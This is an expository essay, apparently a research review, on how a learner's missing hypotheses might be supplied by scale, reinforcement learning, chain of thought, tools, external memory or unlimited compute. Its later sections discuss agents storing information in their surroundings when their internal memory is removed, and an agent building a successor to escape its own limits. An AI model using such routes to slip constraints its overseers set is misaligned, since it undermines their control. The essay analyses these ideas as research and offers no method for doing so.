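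Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people and found that β was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature. They then had 12 participants correct the cup's height or angle, with the robot knowing the feature only some of the time. The new method brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than ordinary learning did when the robot didn't know the feature, but there was no significant difference when the robot knew it. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

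The robot avoided a wrong lesson without learning the right one. The detector had also been calibrated on pushes already labelled as relevant or irrelevant, and these involved the same kinds of feature as the later study. The results therefore don't show how well the detector would recognise an unfamiliar gap in the robot's hypothesis class.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to complete demonstrations. The robot assigns a probability to every combination of objective and confidence level, and can stop to ask for help if confidence is low under all the objectives. In one example, the robot's objectives covered efficiency, the table and a laptop, but the demonstration kept the cup away from a person. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over the objectives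 and concentrated on the lowest confidence levels.

They identify a fundamental limitation that applies directly to larger models. A more expressive class is more likely to contain a hypothesis that fits any given correction fairly well, so the robot may attribute the correction to a slightly clumsy push when the class is actually missing the person's objective. It would take many more corrections to show that no single hypothesis fits them all. Enlarging the class can therefore make its remaining gaps harder to notice.

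Asking for help also works better when the robot can identify what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents a method that finds features human demonstrations left unclear and requests more guidance on them. The method chooses among features already on the robot's list, so it addresses uncertainty within the class. It would not suggest distance from the person's body if nobody had listed that feature.

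### What more compute adds to the search

A learner with more compute can run more checks, but more checks produce more false alarms. Twenty independent checks that each fail 5% of the time under a correct model will produce at least one failure 64% of the time. A stricter threshold fixes this but requires more simulations, because estimating a one-in-20,000 tail probability takes many more than 20,000 simulated datasets. Builders can also hold out some data or tasks for testing, as they do with coding agents.

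More compute also lets a learner consider richer alternatives. If the coin learner adds hypotheses in which each flip depends on the one before, it will soon discover the alternation. It could go on to hypotheses in which each flip depends on the last 20, but there are about a million possible sequences of that length. If the coin followed an arbitrary rule based on those sequences, 1,000 flips would contain almost no repeated sequences. The learner would then face the same problem as in Jiang's construction, and more calculation couldn't make up for the missing repetitions.

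The newcomer's chances of discovering the orchard depend on how the fruit reaches the stall. If the seller finishes one orchard's crate before opening the next, good papayas come in streaks, and the newcomer could tell by counting runs that something is missing. If the seller mixes the crates thoroughly, the record of colour, softness and taste looks the same as it would if taste were pure chance. No amount of analysis of that record would then reveal the orchard, but the newcomer could find it by reading the labels on the crates.

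## Estimating how model size, training and longer reasoning change the class

Reading the crate labels would give the newcomer an input that was missing. More compute can also change a learner's class without changing its inputs, in two ways. It can add a hypothesis that the learner could not represent before, as when the fruit exporter's larger papaya sorter became able to draw curved boundaries. Or it can activate a hypothesis that the learner could always represent but that had very little weight or that training had not yet reached.

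Bayesian updating can give more weight to hypotheses already in a learner's class, but it can't add new ones. In a neural network, reweighting hypotheses is hard to distinguish from adding them, because nobody can list the network's hypotheses and their weights. The difference matters for ruling out a behaviour. Keeping a network too small to represent the behaviour is enough to rule it out, but a network that can represent the behaviour and hasn't learned it may do so with more training, even if its size stays the same.

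### How much larger models can represent

The main evidence that larger language models represent more comes from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The loss here is the average log-loss per token, a token being a word or part of a word. Hoffmann and co-authors published the best-known law in 2022:

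L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are fitted constants. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) explains what each term means. E is a floor that comes from the process generating the data, the term with N is the error from a model's finite capacity, and the term with D is the error from finite data and training. The term with N therefore estimates how much a model loses because its class is too small.

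*Predict before you train* (2026), a study of scaling in particle physics, gives the fitted exponents for language as α = 0.34 for model size and β = 0.28 for data. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore divides the size term by 70^0.34, or about 4.2, so the larger model loses about 24% as much through its limited size as the smaller one. Cutting the data term by the same factor would take about 174 times as much text.

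Some of this improvement may be activation. The law describes trained models, and a large network may be easier to train than a small one. The large network could then learn hypotheses that the small one could also represent but did not learn.

The estimate also depends on the floor, E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted data from six language models and found that leaving out E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. E is a floor only for models of this kind with these inputs, because it includes the loss from any regularity that all of them miss. For example, if papaya sorters see only colour and softness, the E fitted to their results would include the effect of the orchard as if it were chance.

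Later laws keep the same structure. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adapts it to models that see the same text several times, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a slightly more general version from theory. None of them shows which regularities a model is missing. Suppose one regularity matters for one token in 100,000, and missing it adds 3 nats to the loss on that token. Learning it would lower the average loss by only 0.00003 nats, and the fit would be the same whether the token was a comma or a drug dose.

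Average loss is a good guide to average performance. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Lower loss on the games predicted a higher success rate on the puzzles after reinforcement learning, with absolute rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99.

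But a smooth overall trend can hide local reversals. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game. The best model size grew with compute overall, but it shrank over one part of the range they studied.

### How more data changes which solution wins

Training a network on more data doesn't add parameters, so it can only change which of the representable hypotheses the network uses. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, describes how this change happens in an ideal Bayesian learner.

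Many different settings of a network's parameters produce nearly the same predictions. The weight of a solution therefore depends on how well it fits and on how many settings produce it. After n observations, the learner has multiplied the weight of a solution with average loss L by about e^(−nL). Meanwhile, the share of parameter settings close enough to the solution to fit about equally well shrinks as n^(−λ). The solution with the most weight is then the one with the lowest value of

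nL + λ log n.

The number λ measures how complex the solution is. For an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but for a neural network solution it can be much lower because many parameters may make no difference.

Suppose a network can represent a simple solution with a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 5, and a complex one with a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 50.

| Observations | Simple solution | Complex solution | Lower value |
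|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 335 | 635 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 3,046 | 3,361 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 30,058 | 29,576 | Complex |

The preference switches abruptly to the complex solution near 49,000 observations. At 45,000, that solution has a weight of only about 10^(−14), so tests of the learner's predictions would not detect it. Close to the switching point, about 1,000 more observations raise its weight from 1% to 99%. The network could represent both solutions from the start, so the switch is a case of activation.

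Real training adjusts one set of parameters step by step instead of calculating a posterior, and the theory does not guarantee that it follows the Bayesian path. Whether networks make this kind of trade has to be tested experimentally.

### When long training narrows the class in use

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied how it develops in small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In one experiment they used a fixed set of urns, each with a different mix of ball types. Each training sequence was a series of draws from one urn, and the network had to predict the next ball.

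There are two good ways to predict the next draw. A memorising predictor assumes that the draws come from one of the training urns and infers which one. A generalising predictor allows for any mix and estimates it from the balls drawn so far. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training urns but has to store all of them.

Networks behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few urns and like the generalising one when trained on many. Networks trained on an intermediate number began closer to the generalising predictor and moved to the memorising one as training continued. The same pattern appeared in a linear regression task and a classification task.

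Their explanation is a trade between fit and complexity. After N training steps, they model the log-odds in favour of memorising as

γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C,

where ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and measuring the resulting size. The formula has three free constants, which are γ, α and an exponent inside C. Fitting just these three was enough to predict the networks' outputs closely at many stages of training. In the regression task, for example, the predictions explained 97% of the variance on average.

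The change to memorising was an improvement for the training urns, but it replaced a correctly specified learner with a misspecified one for any new urn. After training on two urns, with 25% and 75% red balls, a network that generalises soon learns the right proportion for an urn that is half red. A network that has memorised the two urns instead swings between 25% and 75%, like the coin learner with hypotheses of 0.25 and 0.75. More training compute narrowed the class the network used, although the class it could represent stayed the same.

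It's unclear how far this applies to large language models. The networks were small, and the researchers chose tasks in which two predictors explain nearly all the behaviour. The time before a network switched to memorising also grew faster than the number of urns. The researchers note that if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give similar outputs, a network might never switch.

### Whether a larger class means stranger behaviour

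Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2025 that a very flexible network can still have a strong bias toward simple solutions, and that larger networks tend to have a stronger one. On this view, a larger class needn't produce stranger behaviour, because the extra hypotheses have little weight. A papaya sorter that can draw any boundary would still draw something close to a rectangle if a rectangle fits the data.

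Experiments by Wurgaft et al. support part of this. Their formula only worked with a penalty for complexity, so the networks favoured simple solutions. However, the penalty shrank as the networks got wider, and wider networks memorised more. This is evidence against the idea that larger networks always prefer simplicity more strongly, at least in these tasks.

The preference for simplicity also has a limited effect when a complex hypothesis really fits better. In the Bayesian formula, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only as log n, so the preference delays the complex hypothesis but doesn't exclude it. A simple solution may also not be the one the designers intended. For the machine that sorts papayas from photographs, "take the fruit in the blue crates" may well be simpler than any rule about colour and softness.

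### What intermediate steps make computable

A model can also use more compute by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This doesn't change its parameters, but it may change the range of problems it can solve.

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a list of swaps. A longer list requires more updates to the ball's position, but the number of layers stays the same. If the model writes down the position after each swap, it can read the last position it wrote and make one easy update at a time.

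In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) describe what transformers can compute with different numbers of intermediate steps. The results below, for inputs of length n, combine theirs with earlier work on transformers that answer without intermediate steps.

| Intermediate steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
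| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can solve, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine can play the cup game, since it only has to remember which cup has the ball. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer that answers at once can play it correctly for lists of every length. A transformer that writes about n intermediate steps for a list of length n can. A shorter chain may not help, since *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that, with the form of attention that practical models use, transformers that write only about log n steps remain within TC⁰.

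The gains continue beyond n steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for any reasonable step budget r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that transformers with r(n) steps cannot. For example, transformers with n^1.01 steps are strictly more powerful than those with n steps.

Their proof starts from the known fact that ordinary computers can solve strictly more problems when given enough extra time. Computers and transformers can simulate each other, but the simulation is inefficient in one direction, so this fact alone only shows that a very large increase in steps helps transformers. To prove that a small increase also helps, Le and colleagues suppose that going from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε) steps adds no solvable problems. They then pad the input with blank symbols, which allows more steps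 for essentially the same problem because the step limit grows with input length. This shows that the next small increase would add nothing either, nor the one after that. Enough small increases add up to the very large one, which does help, so the supposition must be false.

These theorems are about addition in the strict sense, because they concern functions that no setting of the parameters could compute in fewer steps. But they only establish that suitable parameters exist. Training may never find them, and a model that hasn't learned to record the ball's position doesn't benefit from extra room to write. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with length, so a deep network may still be able to follow a list of ten swaps without writing out intermediate steps.

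### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

Reinforcement learning doesn't add parameters either, so it can't extend what a network can represent. It can still change the effective class, meaning what the model reaches in practice. Researchers disagree about whether it leads language models to new solutions or only makes them produce their existing ones more often (called sharpening).

The dispute is mostly about tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary success rate, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of how many problems it can solve at all.

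Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in half of its attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, but its pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of one mathematics benchmark than its trained version did. When the researchers ran reinforcement learning themselves, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while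 the rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

They also found that, on a set of competition problems, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't. For two of these problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as its own more typical solutions. Two problems are a small sample, but the result fits the sharpening account.

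*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the lost solutions. When the model rarely solves a problem, most groups of attempts contain no success, and the model learns little from them. Updates from other problems make it favor its usual approach more strongly. The rare correct approach can disappear before training has reinforced it enough.

By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), *ProRL* found the largest expansion where the starting model was weak. *AuXSpec* also has some of the clearest evidence for expansion. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal statements of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7% before. It solved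 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, and split each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from answering before the limit on tokens.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the gain from problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same figure with the two models swapped.

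Most of the improvement came from finishing more answers when the length limit was tight, and from answering more reliably when the starting model already had enough room. Solving problems that were beyond the starting model's reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Even this may overstate the number of new solutions. Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and just 3.5% held up. In one group of 121, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts.

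Yang's sample included a later version of ProRL, whose entire gain on physics came from finishing within the token limit. However, the definition of reach excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens in at least one attempt. Counting these as unsolved would raise this model's reach to 6.7 points. All 20 models also started from models that already reasoned at length, so they had less to gain than a raw base model would.

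### Why sharpening is too simple a description

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sharpened a 4-billion-parameter base model directly, making it favour its own likeliest responses more strongly, and tested it on 120 hard competition problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Direct sharpening recovered no more of that gain than choosing the base model's likeliest token at each step. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model, direct sharpening should have been able to produce the same gain.

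They then let the base model write, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two had different first choices. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Later replacements contributed more, and most of their benefit disappeared when the researchers used the base model's first choice at those positions instead.

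The trained model was therefore making some decisions that the base model usually would not make, although the base model could continue competently once they had been made. The combination also kept more variety than the trained model. It solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

Shen and colleagues could examine individual decisions because chess has a limited number of legal moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose. A 5% threshold is fairly high, though, since a model would sample a move with that probability at least once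 in 16 attempts 56% of the time.

Sampling can't settle whether the starting model could already produce a solution. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the 33 problems that only the trained *AuXSpec* model solved may have been within the starting model's range. Strictly speaking, almost every solution is within that range, because a language model gives every possible token, and therefore every possible solution, some probability, however small. Many tests also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, so some solutions that the model could produce can't appear in the test.

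Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, deals with this by asking whether a model produces complete solutions often enough to find them with a realistic number of attempts. Qu also asks a second question, which is whether the model can carry out the separate steps of a solution when it doesn't have to combine them. The answers give three main cases:

- The model can do the steps and sometimes produces whole solutions. Reinforcement learning makes those solutions more frequent.
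- It can do the steps but almost never combines them. Reinforcement learning may teach the combination, if the model happens on it often enough.
- It can't do some of the steps. It probably needs other training first.

In the second case, improvement is difficult because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. With eight attempts per problem, a solution with a one-in-100,000 chance per attempt appears in about one of every 12,500 groups of attempts. Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some could perform every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution in training. Once they were given a modest number of worked examples of combined steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

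This may explain why other experiments on combining skills disagree. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training set excluded every puzzle whose solution followed a particular pattern, such as dividing one number by another and adding a third, or a longer pattern built on it. The model still learned when to use these patterns, which the base model could already write. The base model very rarely wrote them for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training.

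Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine remembered facts with facts in its prompt, but only if it had first mastered each skill separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples with two linked problems learned to solve chains of up to five. A model that hadn't seen such examples didn't improve at all, even though it could solve each problem on its own. Qu's account would predict both papers' results if the model in the first sometimes combined the skills by chance and the model without examples in the second almost never did.

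A teacher can provide the missing solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's range, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for several families of models. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. In both cases training expanded what the models could solve, but it did so using information from outside the model.

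## Looking for memory and tools outside the learner

A system can also use its surroundings while it works, without a teacher or any update to its parameters. If it can change something there and observe the change later, it has a memory that its designers may not have intended.

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger recalled a reinforcement-learning agent with no memory that learned to store information in the state of the world, but he could not find the source. One commenter remembered a simulated robot whose memory was periodically wiped and which kept information in the position of its arms. Commenters traced the story to OpenAI's 2017 announcement of Roboschool, a collection of simulated robots for training.

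OpenAI's original claim is more modest: "we believe that in some cases the agent uses its arms to store information." The agent was a humanoid robot trained to run towards a flag that kept moving, in one version while cubes knocked it off course. Its controller was a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network whose output depends only on its current input, so it had no memory to wipe.

The announcement describes no test of this belief. One test would be to copy the arm position from one run into another and see whether the robot then behaved as if it had the first run's history. This would be better than freezing the arms, which would not settle the question because a running robot also needs them for balance.

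### What a single mark can do

A small example shows why the idea is plausible. An agent without memory sees a signal that reads "left" or "right", each half the time. It then walks down a corridor to a junction, where it must turn the way the signal indicated. The junction looks the same whichever signal came before. If the agent turns left there with probability p, its chance of success is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

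No choice of p changes the result, and neither does a larger network, because its input at the junction doesn't depend on the signal.

If the agent has a flag that it can raise or lower and can always see, it can succeed every time while still choosing each action from its current observation alone. It raises the flag if the signal is "left" and leaves it down otherwise. At the junction, it turns left if the flag is up and right if it is down.

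With the flag, each step maps an observation and the flag's state to an action and a new flag state. A finite-state machine works the same way, and that kind of machine can play the cup game in the previous section. With k flags, it has 2^k states. A rule from observations to actions therefore acts as a machine with memory when it can write on its surroundings.

Even without a flag, the agent can use its position to record the signal if the corridor is wide enough. It can walk along the left wall after one signal and the right wall after the other. Removing a system's internal memory therefore limits the system only if it also can't store information outside itself.

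*The act of remembering* (2020) formalizes the idea by treating the external memory as part of the environment. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then search for a memoryless rule in this enlarged environment. How we describe the learner depends on where we draw its boundary, as in Jiang's argument about resetting a video game.

Giving a learner memory does not ensure that it finds a good rule for using it. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling trained a simulated cart to fetch and deliver loads. The cart could not see whether it was loaded, but it could set and clear one bit of external memory. Two learning algorithms usually found the best route in the basic version. After the researchers added a second loading place, with a penalty for using it, one algorithm still came close to the best route. The other had the same bit available but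 assigned equal blame to every action in a failed trip, and it did not come close.

### Paths, landmarks and trails

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents benefit from marks they aren't rewarded for making or reading. The paper defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some particular, different observation earlier. In its example, a reader folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she resumes, so when she sees a folded page, she knows she saw it unfolded before.

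Their main theorem concerns how much history an agent has to keep. Let H be a history that contains an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees, and let H′ be the same history without that earlier observation. If O is the next observation, then

I(O; H) = I(O; H′),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof splits the left side into I(O; H′) plus whatever the deleted observation adds once H′ is known. The artifact is still in H′ and already determines the deleted observation, so the addition is zero. If k artifacts each guarantee a different observation, the agent can drop k observations.

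The proof assumes that the artifact also determines when the earlier observation occurred, which a folded page alone may not do. The theorem does not specify how many parameters an agent needs, so Martin and colleagues measured that by experiment. They say an agent has externalised memory if it does at least as well with an artifact as a larger agent of the same design does without one.

The agents had to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. They earned a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Each cell had its own faint noise pattern, and an agent saw only its own cell and the eight around it. Some agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels. Others used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates those values with a neural network. Both kinds of agent chose actions based only on the current observation.

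The researchers drew five fixed artifacts on the grid. In a sixth setting, the agent left a trail that gradually faded. The table gives the linear agents' total reward, averaged over 30 runs.

| What the agent could see | 16 weights per action | 64 weights | 256 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 |
| The shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 |
| A path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 |
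| A path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 |
| A random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 |
| Landmarks, such as circles and squares | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 |
| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much as one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path saved at most 48 weights per action. Their figures suggest that it saved more, because the 64-weight agent still earned far less. Without a path, the smallest agent they tested that matched the 16-weight agent had 256 weights, which puts the saving between 48 and 240.

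The smaller linear agents also had a smaller view. One with 16 weights saw only a patch of four pixels by four, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of capacity from the effect of the view. The DQN agents kept the full view at every size, and the effect was weaker for them. With the shortest path, a network with three layers of 16 units earned 4,313 on average, compared with 4,179 for three layers of 32 units and no path, a difference within the sampling error.

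The agents can't simply have been following lines, since random paths and landmarks helped too. But the fixed artifacts are more like signposts than memories, because the goal never moved and an agent had no need to remember anything from earlier in the episode. A line painted on the floor would not help the agent in the corridor, because it would be the same after either signal.

Only the fading trail recorded what the agent had done. With this trail, an agent with 256 weights significantly outperformed one with 400 weights and no trail, which meets the researchers' criterion. However, the trail-less agents with 400 weights happened to do worse than the trail-less agents with 256. When both agents had 256 weights, the trail's advantage was 757, with a standard error of about 534, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

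Martin and colleagues stress that the effect arose unintentionally. The reward gave agents no incentive to leave or follow a trail. But the environment drew the trail automatically, so the agents never had to learn to make one. Martin and colleagues leave open whether agents can learn to make useful artifacts on purpose, as the humanoid would have had to do with its arms.

### Files and programs for language models

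A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, observed that any deterministic model with this limit, however large, is equivalent to a finite-state machine. Schuurmans then connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory. A simple program fetched each prompt from the memory, passed it to the model and stored the results. With its parameters unchanged, the model could then simulate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

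Schuurmans only had to check the model's answers to a finite set of prompts, because the simulated machine has 15 states and two symbols. A table with 30 entries could have replaced the model. The gain in power therefore comes from the memory and the loop, and Schuurmans had to write the instructions for using them. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) considers the result weaker because it needs extra software to manage the exchange between model and memory.

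More recent models can write such instructions themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment and give the model only the prompt's length and a short extract. The model writes code to search and divide the text, and can call other copies of a language model on the pieces.

They tested this on questions about collections of 1,000 documents, each collection totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero because the text did not fit in its window of 272,000 tokens. With the text held outside the window, it answered 91.3% correctly. Another task fit in the window, at 32,000 tokens, but required comparing nearly every pair of entries. The external workspace raised GPT-5's score on that task from 0.1 to 58.0 out of 100, so it also helped with inputs that were short enough to fit.

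Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, measured what happens when a model gets a whole computer. They tested seven models from 2025 on six kinds of task, first with text alone and then with files, a terminal, the programming language Python and internet access. Some of the results, as percentages, were:

| Model and task | Text only | With a computer |
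|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mathematics | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, mathematics | 26.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5, biomedicine | 55.8 | 49.0 |
| MiniMax-M2, following instructions | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 46.0 | 32.5 |

Most of the stronger models improved on most tasks. In one chemistry problem, a model had to predict properties of compounds from their names alone, and it installed a program that converts the names into molecular structures. This goes further than the flag in the corridor because other people wrote the program, and it brought in knowledge of chemistry that the model may not have had.

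Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, got worse in four of the six areas. It took nearly twice as many turns as the stronger models but rarely used the computer for anything productive.

One of the paper's comparisons overstates the benefit of files. When the models had a computer, moving long documents from the prompt into files raised the average score from 35.6 to 49.6. Most of that gain came from two models that did very badly with the documents in the prompt. Without a computer, and with the documents in the prompt, the seven models averaged 47.6, so the real improvement was about two points.

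### A successor without the flaw

An agent could also escape a limit by building a replacement for itself. In the thread under Krueger's post, dxu gives the example of an agent that is certain 51 is prime. It leaves this belief out of its successor's code because it expects any competent reasoner to reach the same conclusion. The successor then does the arithmetic and finds that 51 is not prime.

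Krueger replied to Byrnes that arguments about self-modification all seem to rest on implicit assumptions about how the AI works inside. This argument works only if the agent designs its successor from scratch, because copying its own code onto a faster machine would copy the error too. It also requires that the agent not check the successor too closely. If the agent tests the successor on a list of numbers, it will see the answer for 51 and conclude that the successor has a bug.

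The argument also works only if the successor can discover the truth by itself. Arithmetic is enough to discover 51, but not to discover a hypothesis about the outside world that the parent never considered. A newcomer who has never thought of orchards has no reason to build a successor that records them.

A successor might still gain the missing hypothesis by accident, if its parent gave it a more general way of learning. Suppose the coin learner with hypotheses of 0.25 and 0.75 evaluates a successor that starts by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under the parent's beliefs, the successor's expected loss over 1,000 flips would be about 2 nats higher than the parent's, because the successor gives weight to chances that the parent has ruled out. If the coin is fair, the successor's expected loss would be about 128 nats lower than the parent's.

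The parent would therefore choose the better successor only if that successor were easier to build or took less compute to run. More exact calculations would not reveal the benefit to the parent, because they would use the same two hypotheses. Dxu's agent loses its error because ordinary arithmetic is simpler than arithmetic with an exception for 51. The same reasoning suggests that the successor would inherit the narrow class if that class were the simpler one.

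Another commenter in the thread pointed out that some restrictions might persist in a strange form. For example, an agent that cares only about the next hour would build a successor that still cares only about that same hour long after the hour has passed.

### How much of the gain needs compute

The corridor agent needs only interaction. One visible mark takes it from 50% to 100%, which no amount of compute could do without the mark. Learning to use the mark takes some trial and error, but the cart in Peshkin and colleagues' experiments needed at most 1,000 short trips.

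Language models can sometimes use tools instead of more compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that giving Kimi-K2-Thinking a computer raised its mathematics score from 90.2% to 94.4% and cut its average tokens per problem from about 26,000 to 15,000. Qwen3-Coder gained much more, but it also used about four times as many tokens, so part of its gain may come from the extra computation.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab removed the model's ability to call other copies. On the document collections, their system still scored 88.0, so holding the text outside the model accounts for nearly all of that gain. On the task of comparing pairs, it scored 43.9 without the calls and 76.0 with three levels of them, so the calls mattered there. The version with three levels still cost less per question, partly because the calls went to a smaller, cheaper model.

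Building a successor is different because the agent has to design and probably train a new system. That could take a lot of compute, and the agent might also need permission to run the new system.

Weaker models also need training with tools before tools help them. Qwen3-4B's mathematics score with a computer rose from 32.5% to 53.3% after reinforcement learning on general reading tasks in which the documents were stored in files and the model could use the computer. Training with the same method and tasks but no computer raised that score only to 33.1%.

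## Asking whether unlimited compute would complete the class

Larger models, longer training and better tools each add some of the hypotheses missing from a learner's class, but not all of them. With unlimited compute, a learner could instead start with every hypothesis a computer can represent. The standard model of such a learner is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the idealised agent from the first section.

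### A learner that considers every program

AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs. Each one takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs what AIXI will observe and how much reward it will get. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about a thousand times as much weight. *Embedded Agency* gives the rule by which AIXI chooses its action a_k at step k, if it will stop at step m:

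a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The final sum adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a particular history of observations (o) and rewards (r) when run on a universal computer U. The rest of the formula represents planning, averaging over what AIXI might see at each future step and assuming that AIXI always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

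The earlier bound for averages over finite classes applies here too, so if a 100-bit program generates everything AIXI sees, AIXI's total log-loss is at most 100 × log 2, or about 69 nats. But even a complete class doesn't supply missing inputs, such as the labels on the papaya crates.

No computer can run AIXI, the most complete learner in the theory. Calculating its weights exactly would require determining which programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so the class excludes any environment with a second AIXI in it.

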